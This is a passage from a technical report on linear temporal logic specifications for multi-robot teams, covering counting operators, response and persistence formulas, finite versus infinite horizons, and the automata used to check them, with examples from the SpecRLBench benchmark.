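In LTL, each count becomes a disjunction over all subsets K of I that contain exactly k robots. The disjunct for K is F(⋀ αᵢ) for Sync and ⋀ F αᵢ for Async, where i ranges over K. The green count above, for example, becomes F(g0 ∧ g1) ∨ F(g0 ∧ g2) ∨ F(g1 ∧ g2). If I contains N robots, the number of disjuncts is N choose k, or N!/(k!(N − k)!), and each involves k robots.

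| Requirement | Number of cases | Propositions to write |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 3 robots | 3 | 6 |
| At least 5 of 10 robots | 252 | 1,260 |
| At least 7 of 10 robots | 120 | 840 |

The last row gives the size of Async[{0, …, 9}, m, 7], one of the ten-robot formulas in the tests. For a fixed team size N, the number of cases is largest when k is about half of N, and for 10 of 20 robots it is 184,756. As Guo and colleagues point out, the operators make formulas shorter but don't add expressive power, because the translation always exists.

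A program can avoid this translation's long disjunction by counting. Mitsos, Haesaert and Liu (2026) do this in *Control Barrier Functions for Counting Tasks in Multi-Agent Systems* when they compute control signals that keep at least k robots in a region. Their method goes through the robots one by one, using the fact that a group of k drawn from the first n robots either includes robot n or doesn't. The same idea works for truth values. At least k of the first n robots satisfy α if at least k of the first n − 1 do, or if robot n does and so do at least k − 1 of the first n − 1. With this rule, checking whether at least 5 of 10 robots satisfy α takes at most 50 intermediate results instead of 252 separate cases.

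Async can also need a much larger automaton than Sync, even with a shorter notation. An automaton for Sync needs only two states, "not yet" and "done", because each label shows how many robots satisfy α at that step. An automaton for Async has to track which robots have already satisfied α, since a second visit by the same robot adds nothing. For 7 of 10 robots, the smallest deterministic automaton (one with a single next state for each label) has 849 states: one for each of the 848 sets of at most six robots, and one for "done". A team formula combines many such components, and SpecMAGIC's planner avoids building a single automaton for all of them.

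### Upper limits

The syntax allows negation of counts but not of Req or EachReq. A negated count sets an upper limit. ¬Sync[{0, 1, 2}, b, 2] means that at most one robot is in blue at any moment, so the robots may take turns. ¬Async[{0, 1, 2}, b, 2] means that at most one robot is *ever* in blue. Any of the three may be that robot, but once one has been in blue, the others must never enter. In both cases the limit is one less than the number in the formula, so it is easy to write a limit that is too strict.

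Guo and colleagues suggest ¬Sync for limiting the number of robots that work on the same object, and ¬Async for keeping robots from retrieving out-of-stock items. The first use needs a separate proposition for each object, because if α only means "working on an object", ¬Sync limits the total number of robots working on objects.

A negated count can also be rewritten as a positive one. Sahin and colleagues note that "fewer than k of N robots satisfy α" is equivalent to "at least N − k + 1 robots satisfy ¬α". ¬Sync can therefore express a permanent minimum. For example, ¬Sync[I, ¬p, 9], where p stands for "on patrol", keeps at least two of ten drones on patrol at every step by forbidding nine from being off patrol at once.

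### Earlier languages for counting robots and capabilities

Sahin and colleagues' 2018 paper defines two counting languages. Counting linear temporal logic (cLTL) uses propositions of the form [a, k], which mean that at least k robots satisfy a now, and combines them with the usual LTL operators. The larger language, cLTL+, also allows a whole LTL formula about one robot inside the brackets. If I is the whole team, Sync[I, a, k] can be written as F[a, k] and Async[I, a, k] as [F a, k]. An extension in the same paper restricts a count to a chosen set of robots, such as the drones that carry cameras.

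Both languages allow a count anywhere in a formula, so they can express an order between counts. For example, F([b, 2] ∧ F[g, 3]) requires two robots to be in blue together and, at that moment or later, three to be in green together. Sync and Async can't appear inside a temporal operator, and Sync[I, b, 2] ∧ Sync[I, g, 3] doesn't specify the order. cLTL+ can also require the same robots to do several things. [F(b ∧ F g), 2] means that two robots each visit blue and then green, whereas different pairs of robots can satisfy the two parts of Async[I, b, 2] ∧ Async[I, g, 2].

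Capability Temporal Logic (CaTL) is for teams whose robots have different equipment. Its basic unit is a task that specifies a duration, a region label and a minimum number of robots for each capability (Leahy, Jones and Vasile, 2020, *Fast Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Heterogeneous Teams*). A task might require two robots with moisture sensors and two with ultraviolet sensors in a region for a set time, and a robot with both sensors counts towards both totals. The minimum applies separately to every region with the label. On SpecMAGIC's floor, a CaTL task for two robots in blue would need two robots in each of the two blue zones, while one robot in each is enough for Sync[I, b, 2].

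CaTL's operators have time limits, unlike those of SpecMAGIC and cLTL. But CaTL has no negation, so it can't set an upper limit on the number of agents. *High-Level, Collaborative Task Planning Grammar and Execution for Heterogeneous Agents* (2024) points out that CaTL also can't require the same robot to take both an ultraviolet measurement and a thermal image.

In *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination from CaTL+ Specifications*, Liu, Leahy and colleagues (2022) add negation and remove another restriction. Neither cLTL nor CaTL can say that three robots eventually reach a region without requiring them to be there together. For delivering supplies after a disaster, this is needlessly strict, because each robot should drop its load and move on. In CaTL+, ⟨φ, c, k⟩ means that at least k robots with capability c satisfy φ, where φ may be a temporal formula about a single robot. One of their examples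 is a prerequisite, a headcount and a deadline in one formula:

¬⟨bridge, Ground, 1⟩ U_[0,5] ⟨bridge, Inspection, 2⟩

No ground vehicle may be on the bridge until two inspection vehicles are over it together, and this must happen within 5 time units.

The table compares the shortest forms. "None" means the language's counting notation has no compact form for the requirement. The CaTL+ formulas omit time limits, and c is a capability that all the robots have.

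| Requirement | SpecMAGIC | cLTL | cLTL+ | CaTL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots in blue together | Sync[I, b, 2] | F[b, 2] | F[b, 2] | F⟨b, c, 2⟩ |
| Two robots in blue, each at any time | Async[I, b, 2] | none | [F b, 2] | ⟨F b, c, 2⟩ |
| Two robots that each visit blue, then green | none | none | [F(b ∧ F g), 2] | ⟨F(b ∧ F g), c, 2⟩ |
| Never three robots in blue together | ¬Sync[I, b, 3] | G ¬[b, 3] | G ¬[b, 3] | G ¬⟨b, c, 3⟩ |

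All of these languages count robots, but a user may want to count something else. Guo and colleagues suggest Async for requiring visits to a certain number of areas, but three robots can satisfy Async[I, α, 3] by visiting the same area. *Scalable Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Coordination under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) has a more general count, which requires at least k formulas in a given list to be true. With one formula per area, each true if some robot visits that area, this counts the areas visited. Repeated events need another notation, such as the one in *Counting CTL* (2012), which counts events along a run. It can express, for example, that at most ten other processes enter their critical sections before a waiting process enters its own.

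## Response, recurrence and persistence across agents

A response constraint, G(a → F b), requires that whenever a holds, b holds then or later, whereas Req and EachReq restrict what must come before an event. If a describes one robot's action and b another's, the second robot must act when the first does or at some later time. Designers of tasks that never end often combine such constraints with recurrence, GF a ("a holds infinitely often"), and persistence, FG a ("from some moment on, a always holds").

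Software engineers have long written response requirements. The usual example is that a program that requests a resource must eventually get it. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and classified 245 of them as responses, more than any other type.

### From formula to automaton

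G(b0 → F y1) requires that whenever robot 0 is in blue, robot 1 is in yellow at that step or a later one. The implication holds automatically at steps where robot 0 is outside blue. A trace therefore violates the formula only if robot 0 is in blue at some step and robot 1 is never in yellow from that step on.

A Büchi automaton needs two states to check this. The initial state, q₀, means "no request pending" and is the only accepting state. The other state, q₁, means "request pending".

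| Current state | Label | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | contains b0 but not y1 | q₁ |
| q₀ | anything else | q₀ |
| q₁ | contains y1 | q₀ |
| q₁ | does not contain y1 | q₁ |

If a label contains both b0 and y1, robot 1 answers the request in the same step that robot 0 makes it, so the next state is q₀. The automaton accepts a trace with infinitely many requests as long as there are also infinitely many answers, because it then returns to q₀ infinitely often. If a request never gets an answer, the automaton stays in q₁ forever and rejects the trace.

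### Two robots that oblige each other

One of the infinite-horizon formulas that Guo and colleagues use in SpecRLBench is:

GF b0 ∧ GF g1 ∧ G(b0 → F y1) ∧ G(g1 → F m0) ∧ G ¬(y0 ∨ b1)

Robot 0 must be in blue infinitely often, and robot 1 in green infinitely often. Each time robot 0 is in blue, robot 1 must be in yellow then or later. Each time robot 1 is in green, robot 0 must be in magenta then or later. Robot 0 must never be in yellow, and robot 1 must never be in blue.

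The trace that repeats {b0}, {y1}, {g1}, {m0} forever satisfies this formula. The table shows one round and the start of the next, with the state of each response automaton after it reads the label.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True proposition | b0 | y1 | g1 | m0 | b0 |
| G(b0 → F y1) | pending | none pending | none pending | none pending | pending |
| G(g1 → F m0) | none pending | none pending | pending | none pending | none pending |

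Both recurrence clauses hold, since b0 is true at steps 0, 4, 8, … and g1 is true at steps 2, 6, 10, …. Every request is answered one step later. The propositions y0 and b1 are never true.

The formula looks as if it ties the robots closely together, but it doesn't tie them together at all. If robot 0 is in blue infinitely often and each of these visits requires a later (or simultaneous) visit to yellow, then robot 1 must be in yellow infinitely often. Conversely, if robot 1 is in yellow infinitely often, F y1 holds at every step, and so does the response rule. Given GF b0, the rule G(b0 → F y1) is therefore equivalent to GF y1. The same argument turns G(g1 → F m0) into GF m0, and the whole formula is equivalent to:

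(GF b0 ∧ GF m0 ∧ G ¬y0) ∧ (GF g1 ∧ GF y1 ∧ G ¬b1)

Each bracket uses only one robot's propositions, so the goal is independent, although Guo and colleagues describe their infinite-horizon team formulas as mixed. Robot 0 can shuttle between blue and magenta, and robot 1 between green and yellow, without information about each other's position.

### Rules that hold because nothing happens

Without the clause GF b0, robot 0 can satisfy G(b0 → F y1) by never entering blue, whatever robot 1 does. The rule then holds vacuously. A team that learns to maximise the probability of satisfying this rule alone may learn only to keep robot 0 out of blue, which satisfies the rule with probability 1.

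GF b0 rules this out but also removes the link between the robots. The weaker clause F b0, which requires only one visit to blue, keeps the link. Suppose that robot 0 is in blue only at step 1 and robot 1 is in yellow only at step 2. This run satisfies F b0 ∧ G(b0 → F y1), and a run with the visits at steps 3 and 4 instead also satisfies it. But if robot 0 follows its schedule from the second run and robot 1 follows its schedule from the first, the combined run violates the formula, because robot 0 is in blue at step 3 and robot 1 is in yellow only at step 2. If the robots' goals were independent, any combination of individually acceptable traces would satisfy them.

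A designer who wants requests to recur forever and the robots' visits to depend on each other can add a prerequisite. With y1 EachReq b0, robot 1 may start a visit to yellow only if robot 0 has visited blue since robot 1's last visit to yellow, so robot 1 can no longer shuttle at its own pace. Dwyer and colleagues note that response and precedence rules are often combined this way.

### Deadlines

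F sets no time limit. A trace satisfies G(b0 → F y1) even if robot 1 answers the first request after 10 steps, the second after 100 and the third after 1,000, and the delays keep growing forever.

A designer can set a limit with X. The following formula allows robot 1 at most three steps:

G(b0 → (y1 ∨ X y1 ∨ X X y1 ∨ X X X y1))

Its automaton needs five states: one for "no request pending", three that record the age of the oldest pending request, and one for failure. Later requests don't need their own states, because a visit to yellow answers every pending request at once. A limit of k steps requires k + 2 states and k + 1 copies of y1 in the formula. A realistic limit in SpecRLBench might be 200 steps, which would require 201 copies. Languages with time limits on their operators, such as CaTL, are more practical for such limits.

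The strictest limit is the *Prompt Reaction* of Menghi and colleagues, G(a → X b), which requires the response at exactly the next step. It suits a robot that must switch on a light, but rarely one that must drive across the floor in response to another robot's action.

### Repeated requests and standing answers

In the trace {b0}, ∅, {b0}, ∅, {b0}, {y1}, robot 0 visits blue three times and robot 1 visits yellow once, which is enough to satisfy G(b0 → F y1). According to the *Response Property Pattern* page of Dwyer and colleagues' online catalogue, the pattern doesn't require a separate effect for each cause. That is fine if b0 means "robot 0 has sounded the alarm", but not if robot 0 leaves a parcel each time and robot 1 can carry only one.

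Robot 1 can also satisfy the rule without responding to anything. If it parks in yellow at the start and never leaves, y1 is true at every step and every request counts as answered immediately. The designer probably meant that robot 1 should arrive in yellow, but y1 only means that it *is* in yellow. An arrival is a change in y1 from false to true, and *Events in Property Patterns* extends the pattern catalogue to such changes. In plain LTL, ¬y1 ∧ X y1 is true at the step just before robot 1 arrives, so G(b0 → F(¬y1 ∧ X y1)) requires a new arrival after each request.

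The trigger has a similar problem. If robot 0 spends 20 steps in blue, it makes 20 requests. In the trace ∅, {b0}, {b0, y1}, {b0}, robot 1 comes while robot 0 is still in blue, but robot 0 stays one step longer and so makes a request that robot 1 never answers. If only the arrival should count, the rule is G((¬b0 ∧ X b0) → X F y1), and this trace satisfies it. (A robot that starts in blue never arrives there, so the designer has to deal with that case separately.)

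To give every request its own answer, let p mean "robot 0 arrives in blue" and q "robot 1 arrives in yellow". The labelling function can supply both if the state also records where each robot was one step earlier. The formula

G(p → X(¬p U q))

then keeps robot 0 from arriving in blue again before robot 1 arrives in yellow. The two arrivals may coincide, but the new request then needs another, later answer. Menghi and colleagues use a clause of the same form in *Strict Ordered Patrolling*, a pattern for one robot that must visit places in a fixed order over and over again.

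This solution makes robot 0 wait. If robot 0 may instead drop off any number of parcels before robot 1 collects the first, no LTL formula can specify that every parcel gets its own collection, because the formula's automaton would have to keep an unlimited count.

### Who is responsible?

Suppose that robot 1 breaks down on open floor at step 50, and robot 0 enters blue at step 60. The run violates G(b0 → F y1). One can blame robot 1 for not going to yellow, or robot 0 for making a request that nobody could answer. The logic doesn't favour either view, since b0 → F y1 is equivalent to its contrapositive, G ¬y1 → ¬b0. The rule can therefore equally well be written as

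G(G ¬y1 → ¬b0)

which means that robot 0 must stay out of blue whenever robot 1 is never going to be in yellow again. In this form it looks like a restriction on robot 0, though one that robot 0 can hardly follow without knowing the future.

Responsibility is easier to trace if each robot has its own rule. In one scenario that Menghi and colleagues developed with the companies Bosch and PAL Robotics, hospital staff need towels from a store room. One robot loads the towels onto a mobile platform, which takes them to the nurse. The single rule G(request → F delivered) fails in the same way whichever robot is at fault. A designer could instead write G(request → F loaded) ∧ G(loaded → F delivered). If the loading robot never acts, only the left-hand rule fails. The platform's rule holds vacuously, which is what the designer wants here, because the platform is not at fault if it was never loaded.

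A designer can also restrict what either robot does while a request is pending. *Property Specification Pattern Notes* rewrites F b as true U b, then replaces "true" with a condition that must hold until b does. G(b0 → (¬m1 U y1)) keeps robot 1 out of magenta from the request until it reaches yellow. G(b0 → (¬m0 U y1)) instead keeps robot 0 out of magenta until robot 1 reaches yellow. Dwyer and colleagues found 41 responses with this kind of restriction in their survey.

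A robot with a clear duty to respond may still fail if it cannot observe the trigger. If the response time is unlimited, robot 1 can satisfy the rule by going to yellow again and again, whether or not there has been a request. With the three-step limit, it would have to be in yellow at least once in every four consecutive steps, so it could hardly ever leave. If the formula also contains y1 EachReq b0, unrequested visits are violations, so robot 1 has to see robot 0 in blue or receive a message. Designers can test a response rule by checking whether a robot could satisfy it without observing the trigger and with an acceptable amount of extra effort. If so, the team doesn't need communication for that rule.

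### A missing F

Another of the response formulas in SpecRLBench appears in print as:

GF m0 ∧ GF y1 ∧ G(m0 → F g1) ∧ G(y1 → g0) ∧ G ¬(m1 ∨ b0)

The rule G(y1 → g0) has no F, unlike the other five response rules in the benchmark's team formulas, so the omission is probably a misprint. Such errors are not unusual. Dwyer and colleagues judged about 10 of their 555 specifications to be clearly wrong.

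With the F, whenever robot 1 is in yellow, robot 0 must be in green at that step or a later one. Without it, robot 0 must be in green at every step at which robot 1 is in yellow, so the response becomes an invariant, a condition that each step of the run must satisfy on its own. The trace that repeats {m0}, {g1}, {y1}, {g0} satisfies the version with F but violates the printed version at step 2, when robot 1 is in yellow and robot 0 is not in green. The trace that repeats {m0}, {g1}, {g0}, {g0, y1} satisfies both.

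The change also moves the practical burden from one robot to the other. Under G(y1 → F g0), robot 1 can go to yellow at any time, and robot 0 must be in green then or later. Under G(y1 → g0), robot 1 must wait until robot 0 is in green, and robot 0 must stay there until robot 1 has left yellow. The version with F splits into local clauses, like the formula in the earlier example, while the printed version requires the robots to coordinate closely.

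An invariant also tolerates much less error than a response rule. Robot 0 can arrive late and still satisfy a response rule, but a single bad step violates an invariant permanently. Suppose that each time robot 1 visits yellow, there is an independent 1% chance that robot 0 is out of place. The chance of getting through 100 visits without a violation is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the chance of getting through infinitely many is zero.

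G(a → b) is sensible in other settings, such as when a single robot has to start an action as soon as it reaches a place. Menghi and colleagues call it *Instantaneous Reaction* and found 318 examples among 1,216 formulas written for Spectra, a development environment for robots. A reader of G(y1 → g0) therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether the author forgot the F.

### Recurring together and settling down

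The benchmark's recurrence formulas do link the robots. One of them is:

GF(b0 ∧ g1) ∧ GF(g0 ∧ y1) ∧ G ¬(y0 ∨ m1)

The formula GF(b0 ∧ g1) ∧ GF(g0 ∧ y1) requires that robot 0 is in blue while robot 1 is in green at infinitely many steps, and that robot 0 is in green while robot 1 is in yellow at infinitely many steps. The trace that repeats {b0, g1}, {g0, y1} satisfies it. GF(b0 ∧ g1) implies GF b0 ∧ GF g1, but the converse is false. In the trace that repeats {b0}, {y1}, {g1}, {m0}, robot 0 keeps returning to blue and robot 1 keeps returning to green, but never at the same step.

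The team language in SpecMAGIC has no equivalent of GF(b0 ∧ g1), because it does not allow joint conditions inside a temporal operator. In the same work, Guo and colleagues use GF for single robots, as in GF m ∧ GF b ∧ G ¬g, and use EachReq to link robots in endless tasks.

Recurrence, like response, puts no bound on the waiting time, so the gaps between meetings may keep growing. GF b0 also does not require robot 0 to leave blue between visits, because a robot that stays there forever is in blue infinitely often. In practice another clause usually forces it to move, as GF m0 does if the zones are separate.

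Persistence behaves differently. In SpecRLBench, Guo and colleagues use this formula:

FG(y0 ∧ m1) ∧ G ¬(g0 ∨ b0 ∨ y1 ∨ b1)

FG(y0 ∧ m1) requires that, from some step on, robot 0 is always in yellow and robot 1 is always in magenta. This is equivalent to FG y0 ∧ FG m1, so each robot can settle in its zone regardless of when the other does. If robot 0 settles at step 40 and robot 1 at step 90, y0 ∧ m1 holds from step 90 onwards. Persistence formulas of this type are therefore independent goals too. With the missing F restored, the recurrence formulas are the only infinite-horizon team formulas in the benchmark that require the robots to coordinate.

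The pattern reverses for "or". GF(y0 ∨ y1) is equivalent to GF y0 ∨ GF y1, because if there is a robot in yellow infinitely often, at least one of the two must be there infinitely often. A designer who wants both robots to share the patrol has to write GF y0 ∧ GF y1. FG(y0 ∨ y1) does not split because, as with G(b0 ∨ b1), the robots may take turns.

Staying in a zone permanently can be hard for a learned policy. If a robot always returns to the zone but has even a 0.1% chance of drifting out at each step it spends there, it will leave infinitely often with probability 1. It then satisfies GF y0 with probability 1 and FG y0 with probability 0. Experiments are finite, so *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) measures persistence by how long the robot has stayed in the zone without a break by the final step.

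### The same forms in pattern catalogues

Most of these formulas have established names. The table compares two catalogues, one by Dwyer and colleagues for software in general and one by Menghi and colleagues for mobile robots.

| Formula | Dwyer and colleagues | Menghi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| G(b0 → F y1) | Response | Delayed Reaction |
| G(b0 → X y1) | Response, next-state variant | Prompt Reaction |
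| G(b0 → (¬m1 U y1)) | Response, constrained variant | none |
| G(y1 → g0) | Universality | Instantaneous Reaction |
| G ¬(y0 ∨ b1) | Absence | Global Avoidance |
| GF b0 ∧ GF m0 | Universality, applied to F b0 and F m0 | Patrolling |
| FG(y0 ∧ m1) | none | none |

The logicians Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli use "response" differently in an older classification. *SPECS Patterns*, a set of lecture slides, summarizes their classification and gives the standard form of a response property as GF p, which is recurrence in this report's terms. The two uses are related. G(a → F b) holds exactly when its automaton is in the state "no request pending" infinitely often, so every response constraint is a recurrence condition on the automaton.

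The *Sequenced Patrolling* template doesn't enforce a sequence, even for one robot. Menghi and colleagues describe it as repeatedly visiting a set of places in sequence, but for blue and green its formula is GF(b0 ∧ F g0). A robot that visits both zones infinitely often always reaches green at some time after each visit to blue, so the formula is equivalent to GF b0 ∧ GF g0, which is ordinary *Patrolling*. The order is lost for the same reason that the response formula lost the link between the robots. *Ordered Patrolling* and *Strict Ordered Patrolling* restore the order with extra "until" clauses, so they are the templates to choose if the order matters.

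## Finite and infinite horizons

Researchers use "finite horizon" for three different things:

- It can describe a formula. The trace is endless, but whenever it satisfies the formula, some finite beginning is enough to establish this. Logicians call such formulas co-safe. F b0 is co-safe because the first visit to blue settles it.
- It can describe a logic. LTLf, or LTL on finite traces, uses the same symbols as LTL, but its traces have a last step.
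- It can describe an experiment in which every episode stops after a fixed number of steps. The time limit changes neither the formula nor the logic.

Suppose an episode stops at step 1,000, and robot 0 has been in neither blue nor yellow. If the trace is the start of an infinite one, F b0 and G ¬y0 are both undecided, since the robot might have entered either zone at step 1,001. LTLf treats the trace as complete, so F b0 is false and G ¬y0 is true. For the finite-horizon tasks in SpecRLBench, Guo and colleagues treat such episodes as undecided. On the cooperative formulas, their best method succeeded in 69% of episodes and violated the formula in 1%, so the other 30% ran out of time.

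### Good and bad prefixes

Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call a finite beginning of a trace a good prefix for φ if every infinite continuation satisfies φ, and a bad prefix if none does. Many prefixes are neither. Consider again the mixed formula

(¬y0 U (b0 ∧ F g0)) ∧ (¬b1 U g1) ∧ (¬(y0 ∨ y1) U (b0 ∧ b1))

The prefix ∅, {g1}, {b0, b1} is neither good nor bad, because robot 0 still has to reach green and may or may not do so. Adding {g0} makes it good. The prefix ∅, {b1} is bad, because robot 1 was in blue before reaching green.

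The definitions cover all sequences of labels, including those the robots cannot produce, so failure can be certain even when the trace has no bad prefix. For example, if two robots are stuck against each other in a narrow corridor, they may have no chance of satisfying F b0 ∧ F g1. The trace so far is still not a bad prefix, because the labels don't record that the robots are stuck.

A prefix can also be bad before it shows a violation. Under G(b0 → X y1) ∧ G(g0 → X ¬y1), a prefix is bad as soon as robot 0 stands where blue and green overlap, since robot 1 would have to be both in yellow and out of it at the next step. Kupferman and Vardi call a bad prefix "informative" if it contains the whole reason for the violation. The prefix in this example must be one step longer to be informative.

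### Safety, co-safety and liveness

A formula is a safety formula if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. It is co-safe if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. Negating a formula of one kind gives a formula of the other. For example, G ¬y0 is a safety formula, and its negation, F y0, is co-safe. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) adds a third class, liveness properties. A property is a liveness property if any finite prefix can be extended to satisfy it, so it has no bad prefixes.

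| Formula | Co-safe | Safety | Liveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(b0 ∧ F g0) | yes | no | yes |
| (¬m1) U g0 | yes | no | no |
| G ¬y0 | no | yes | no |
| G(b0 → (y1 ∨ X y1 ∨ X X y1 ∨ X X X y1)) | no | yes | no |
| G(b0 → F y1) | no | no | yes |
| GF b0 | no | no | yes |
| FG(y0 ∧ m1) | no | no | yes |
| GF b0 ∧ G ¬y0 | no | no | no |

The reach-avoid goal (¬m1) U g0 can fail in two ways. If robot 1 enters magenta before robot 0 reaches green, the trace has a bad prefix, which no continuation can repair. If both robots stay on open floor forever, the trace also violates the formula, but it has no bad prefix, because at every step robot 0 could still have gone to green. The goal is therefore not a safety formula.

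Alpern and Schneider prove that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property, and "until" is one of their examples. The formula (¬m1) U g0 is equivalent to (¬m1 W g0) ∧ F g0. The safety part restricts robot 1, and the liveness part requires robot 0 to eventually achieve g0. In the last row of the table, the two parts are already separate.

Adding a deadline turns a response rule from a liveness property into a safety property. G(b0 → F y1) has no bad prefixes, but if y1 must occur within three steps of b0, the rule is permanently violated as soon as robot 1 misses that deadline.

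A designer can often recognise a co-safe formula from its syntax. Any formula built from atomic propositions and their negations with "and", "or", X and U is co-safe. F is also allowed, since it abbreviates an "until", but G is not. *Extended Markov Games to Learn Multiple Tasks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (León and Belardinelli, 2020) trains teams on formulas of this form. The independent, cooperative and mixed formulas quoted from SpecRLBench also have this form once ¬(m0 ∨ y0) is rewritten as ¬m0 ∧ ¬y0. Checking the syntax this way can miss some co-safe formulas. For example, (G b0) U ¬b0 contains G but only means that robot 0 is outside blue at step 0.

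### LTL on finite traces

De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, observed that researchers in planning and business-process modelling often applied LTL to finite traces, with little discussion of what this changed. In LTLf, a trace has steps 0 to n. Atomic propositions, "not" and "and" work as before, and two clauses change:

- σ, t ⊨ X φ if t < n and φ holds at t + 1;
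- σ, t ⊨ φ U ψ if there is some j with t ≤ j ≤ n at which ψ holds, and φ holds at every step k with t ≤ k < j.

F φ therefore means that φ holds at some step up to the end, and G φ means that φ holds at every step up to the end. X φ is false at the last step, n, for every φ, so ¬X true holds only at that step. De Giacomo and Vardi abbreviate this formula as Last.

¬X φ and X ¬φ also differ at the end of the trace. At step n, ¬X y1 is true and X ¬y1 is false. Under G(b0 → X y1), robot 0 breaks the rule just by being in blue at the last step. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) describes a "weak next" operator that avoids this by requiring φ at the next step only if there is one.

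On finite traces, recurrence (GF a) and persistence (FG a) lose their usual meanings, and both mean "a holds at the last step". GF a requires F a to hold at every step, including the last, where F a is true only if a is true. Conversely, if a is true at the last step, then F a holds at every step. FG a requires a to be true from some step through to the end, and that step can be the last one.

This makes some sensible team goals impossible to satisfy. One example is GF(b0 ∧ g1) ∧ GF(g0 ∧ y1), the recurrence condition from SpecRLBench. On an infinite trace, the robots can satisfy it by alternating between the two arrangements. In LTLf, all four propositions must be true at the last step, so robot 0 must be in the blue and green zones at once, and robot 1 in the green and yellow zones. This is impossible if the zones don't overlap.

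The response rule G(b0 → F y1) keeps a useful meaning: robot 1 must answer every request by the last step.

The table applies both readings to the trace {b0}, {y1}, {b0}, {g0, y1}.

| Formula | The trace ends at step 3 (LTLf) | The trace goes on forever (LTL) |
|---|---|---|
| F(b0 ∧ F g0) | true | true whatever follows |
| (¬y1) U g0 | false | false whatever follows |
| G ¬m0 | true | open |
| F m1 | false | open |
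| G(b0 → F y1) | true | open |
| GF y1 | true | open |
| FG y1 | true | open |
| GF b0 | false | open |

The LTLf verdict can change as the trace grows. If the trace stops after step 0, the response rule is false because the first request has not been answered. The rule is true if the trace stops after step 1, false after step 2 and true again after step 3. If time-limited episodes are scored this way, the scores depend partly on when each episode is cut off.

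For formulas without X, the LTLf verdict is the same as the LTL verdict on a trace that repeats the last label forever. Alpern and Schneider use a similar convention for programs that terminate, repeating the final state. The equivalence also explains why GF and FG coincide in LTLf, since anything that holds infinitely often on such a trace holds at every step from some point on. Assuming that the last label repeats is reasonable for a robot that has parked in yellow and may well stay there, but not for a robot on patrol, which would keep moving after the time limit.

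León and Belardinelli describe LTLf and co-safe LTL as equivalent, but their translation treats Last as an additional atomic proposition. It turns G ¬y0 into (¬y0) U (Last ∧ ¬y0), and a finite prefix can show that this formula holds because Last marks the end of the trace. Without such a proposition, G ¬y0 has no co-safe equivalent. To use the translation, a designer therefore needs a labelling function that detects the end of the mission.

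### Automata for finite and endless tasks

A deterministic finite automaton is enough for a co-safe formula or an LTLf formula. It has finitely many states and exactly one next state for each label, and it accepts a finite trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends. For (¬m1) U g0, three states are enough, with "done" as the only accepting state:

| Current state | Label | Next state |
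|---|---|---|
| waiting | contains g0 | done |
| waiting | contains m1 but not g0 | failed |
| waiting | contains neither | waiting |
| done | anything | done |
| failed | anything | failed |

The automaton reaches "done" exactly when the prefix is good, and it never leaves that state. An automaton for an LTLf formula, however, may leave an accepting state. For example, the two-state automaton for G(b0 → F y1) also works on finite traces. It accepts a trace if it ends in the state "no request pending", but the next visit to blue can take it out of that state.

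*Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2015) computes controllers for LTLf tasks by solving a game on an automaton for the task, in which the controller tries to reach an accepting state. If the task is to answer every request, a controller that decides when the task ends can stop whenever no request is pending, but one with a fixed time limit must make sure that none is pending when the time runs out.

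Kupferman and Vardi show that, in the worst case, an automaton for all the bad prefixes of a safety formula is doubly exponential in the formula's length, and the same holds for the good prefixes of a co-safe formula. Practical formulas usually have smaller automata. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, built automata that detect good and bad prefixes for 54 formulas from the catalogue of Dwyer and colleagues, and the numbers of states were in the same range as the lengths of the formulas.

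An endless task needs a Büchi automaton. The automata for GF b0 and G(b0 → F y1) were deterministic, but no deterministic Büchi automaton exists for FG y0. If one existed, it would have to reach an accepting state whenever robot 0 stayed in yellow long enough, because any trace in which the robot stays in yellow from some point on satisfies the formula. The robot could then leave yellow for one step, return, and stay until the automaton reached an accepting state again. Repeating this forever would give a trace that the automaton accepts, although robot 0 leaves yellow infinitely often and so violates the formula.

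A nondeterministic automaton can handle FG y0 by guessing when the robot has settled. Unrestricted guessing is a problem in a Markov game, however, because the right guess may depend on random events that have not happened yet. According to *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017), Courcoubetis and Yannakakis introduced limit-deterministic Büchi automata as a compromise, in order to check whether a random system satisfies an LTL formula with probability 1.

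A limit-deterministic automaton has two halves. All its guesses concern a single jump from the initial half to the accepting half, which it makes without reading a label. Everything else is deterministic. For FG y0:

- The initial half has one state, which the automaton keeps whatever the label, until it jumps.
- The jump leads to the accepting state in the other half. The automaton stays there as long as every label contains y0.
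- The first label without y0 sends it to a rejecting state, from which it cannot return.

Suppose robot 0 is outside yellow for the last time at step 39. Jumping before the automaton reads the label for that step leads to rejection, while jumping at any point afterward leads to acceptance. The automaton can therefore delay the jump, but it must eventually make it.

These limited guesses are enough for every LTL formula. *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic* (Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, 2016) presents a translation in which the automaton guesses which subformulas of the form G ψ will eventually hold, and its deterministic part checks the guess. For FG y0, the only such subformula is G y0.

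Hammond and colleagues make the jump an extra action in the product game. This action changes the automaton's state but not the environment's. The agents therefore have to learn when to jump as well as how to move. If robot 0 jumps too soon and then leaves yellow, the automaton rejects the run, even if the robot later returns and stays there forever.

### Storing an endless plan

A planner can store an endless plan as a finite prefix followed by a cycle that repeats forever. For the recurrence formula GF(b0 ∧ g1) ∧ GF(g0 ∧ y1) ∧ G ¬(y0 ∨ m1), one plan has this trace:

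∅, ∅, ({b0, g1}, ∅, {g0, y1}, ∅)^ω

Here ω means the part in brackets repeats forever. The robots drive to their first zones in the prefix, then alternate between the two arrangements in the cycle.

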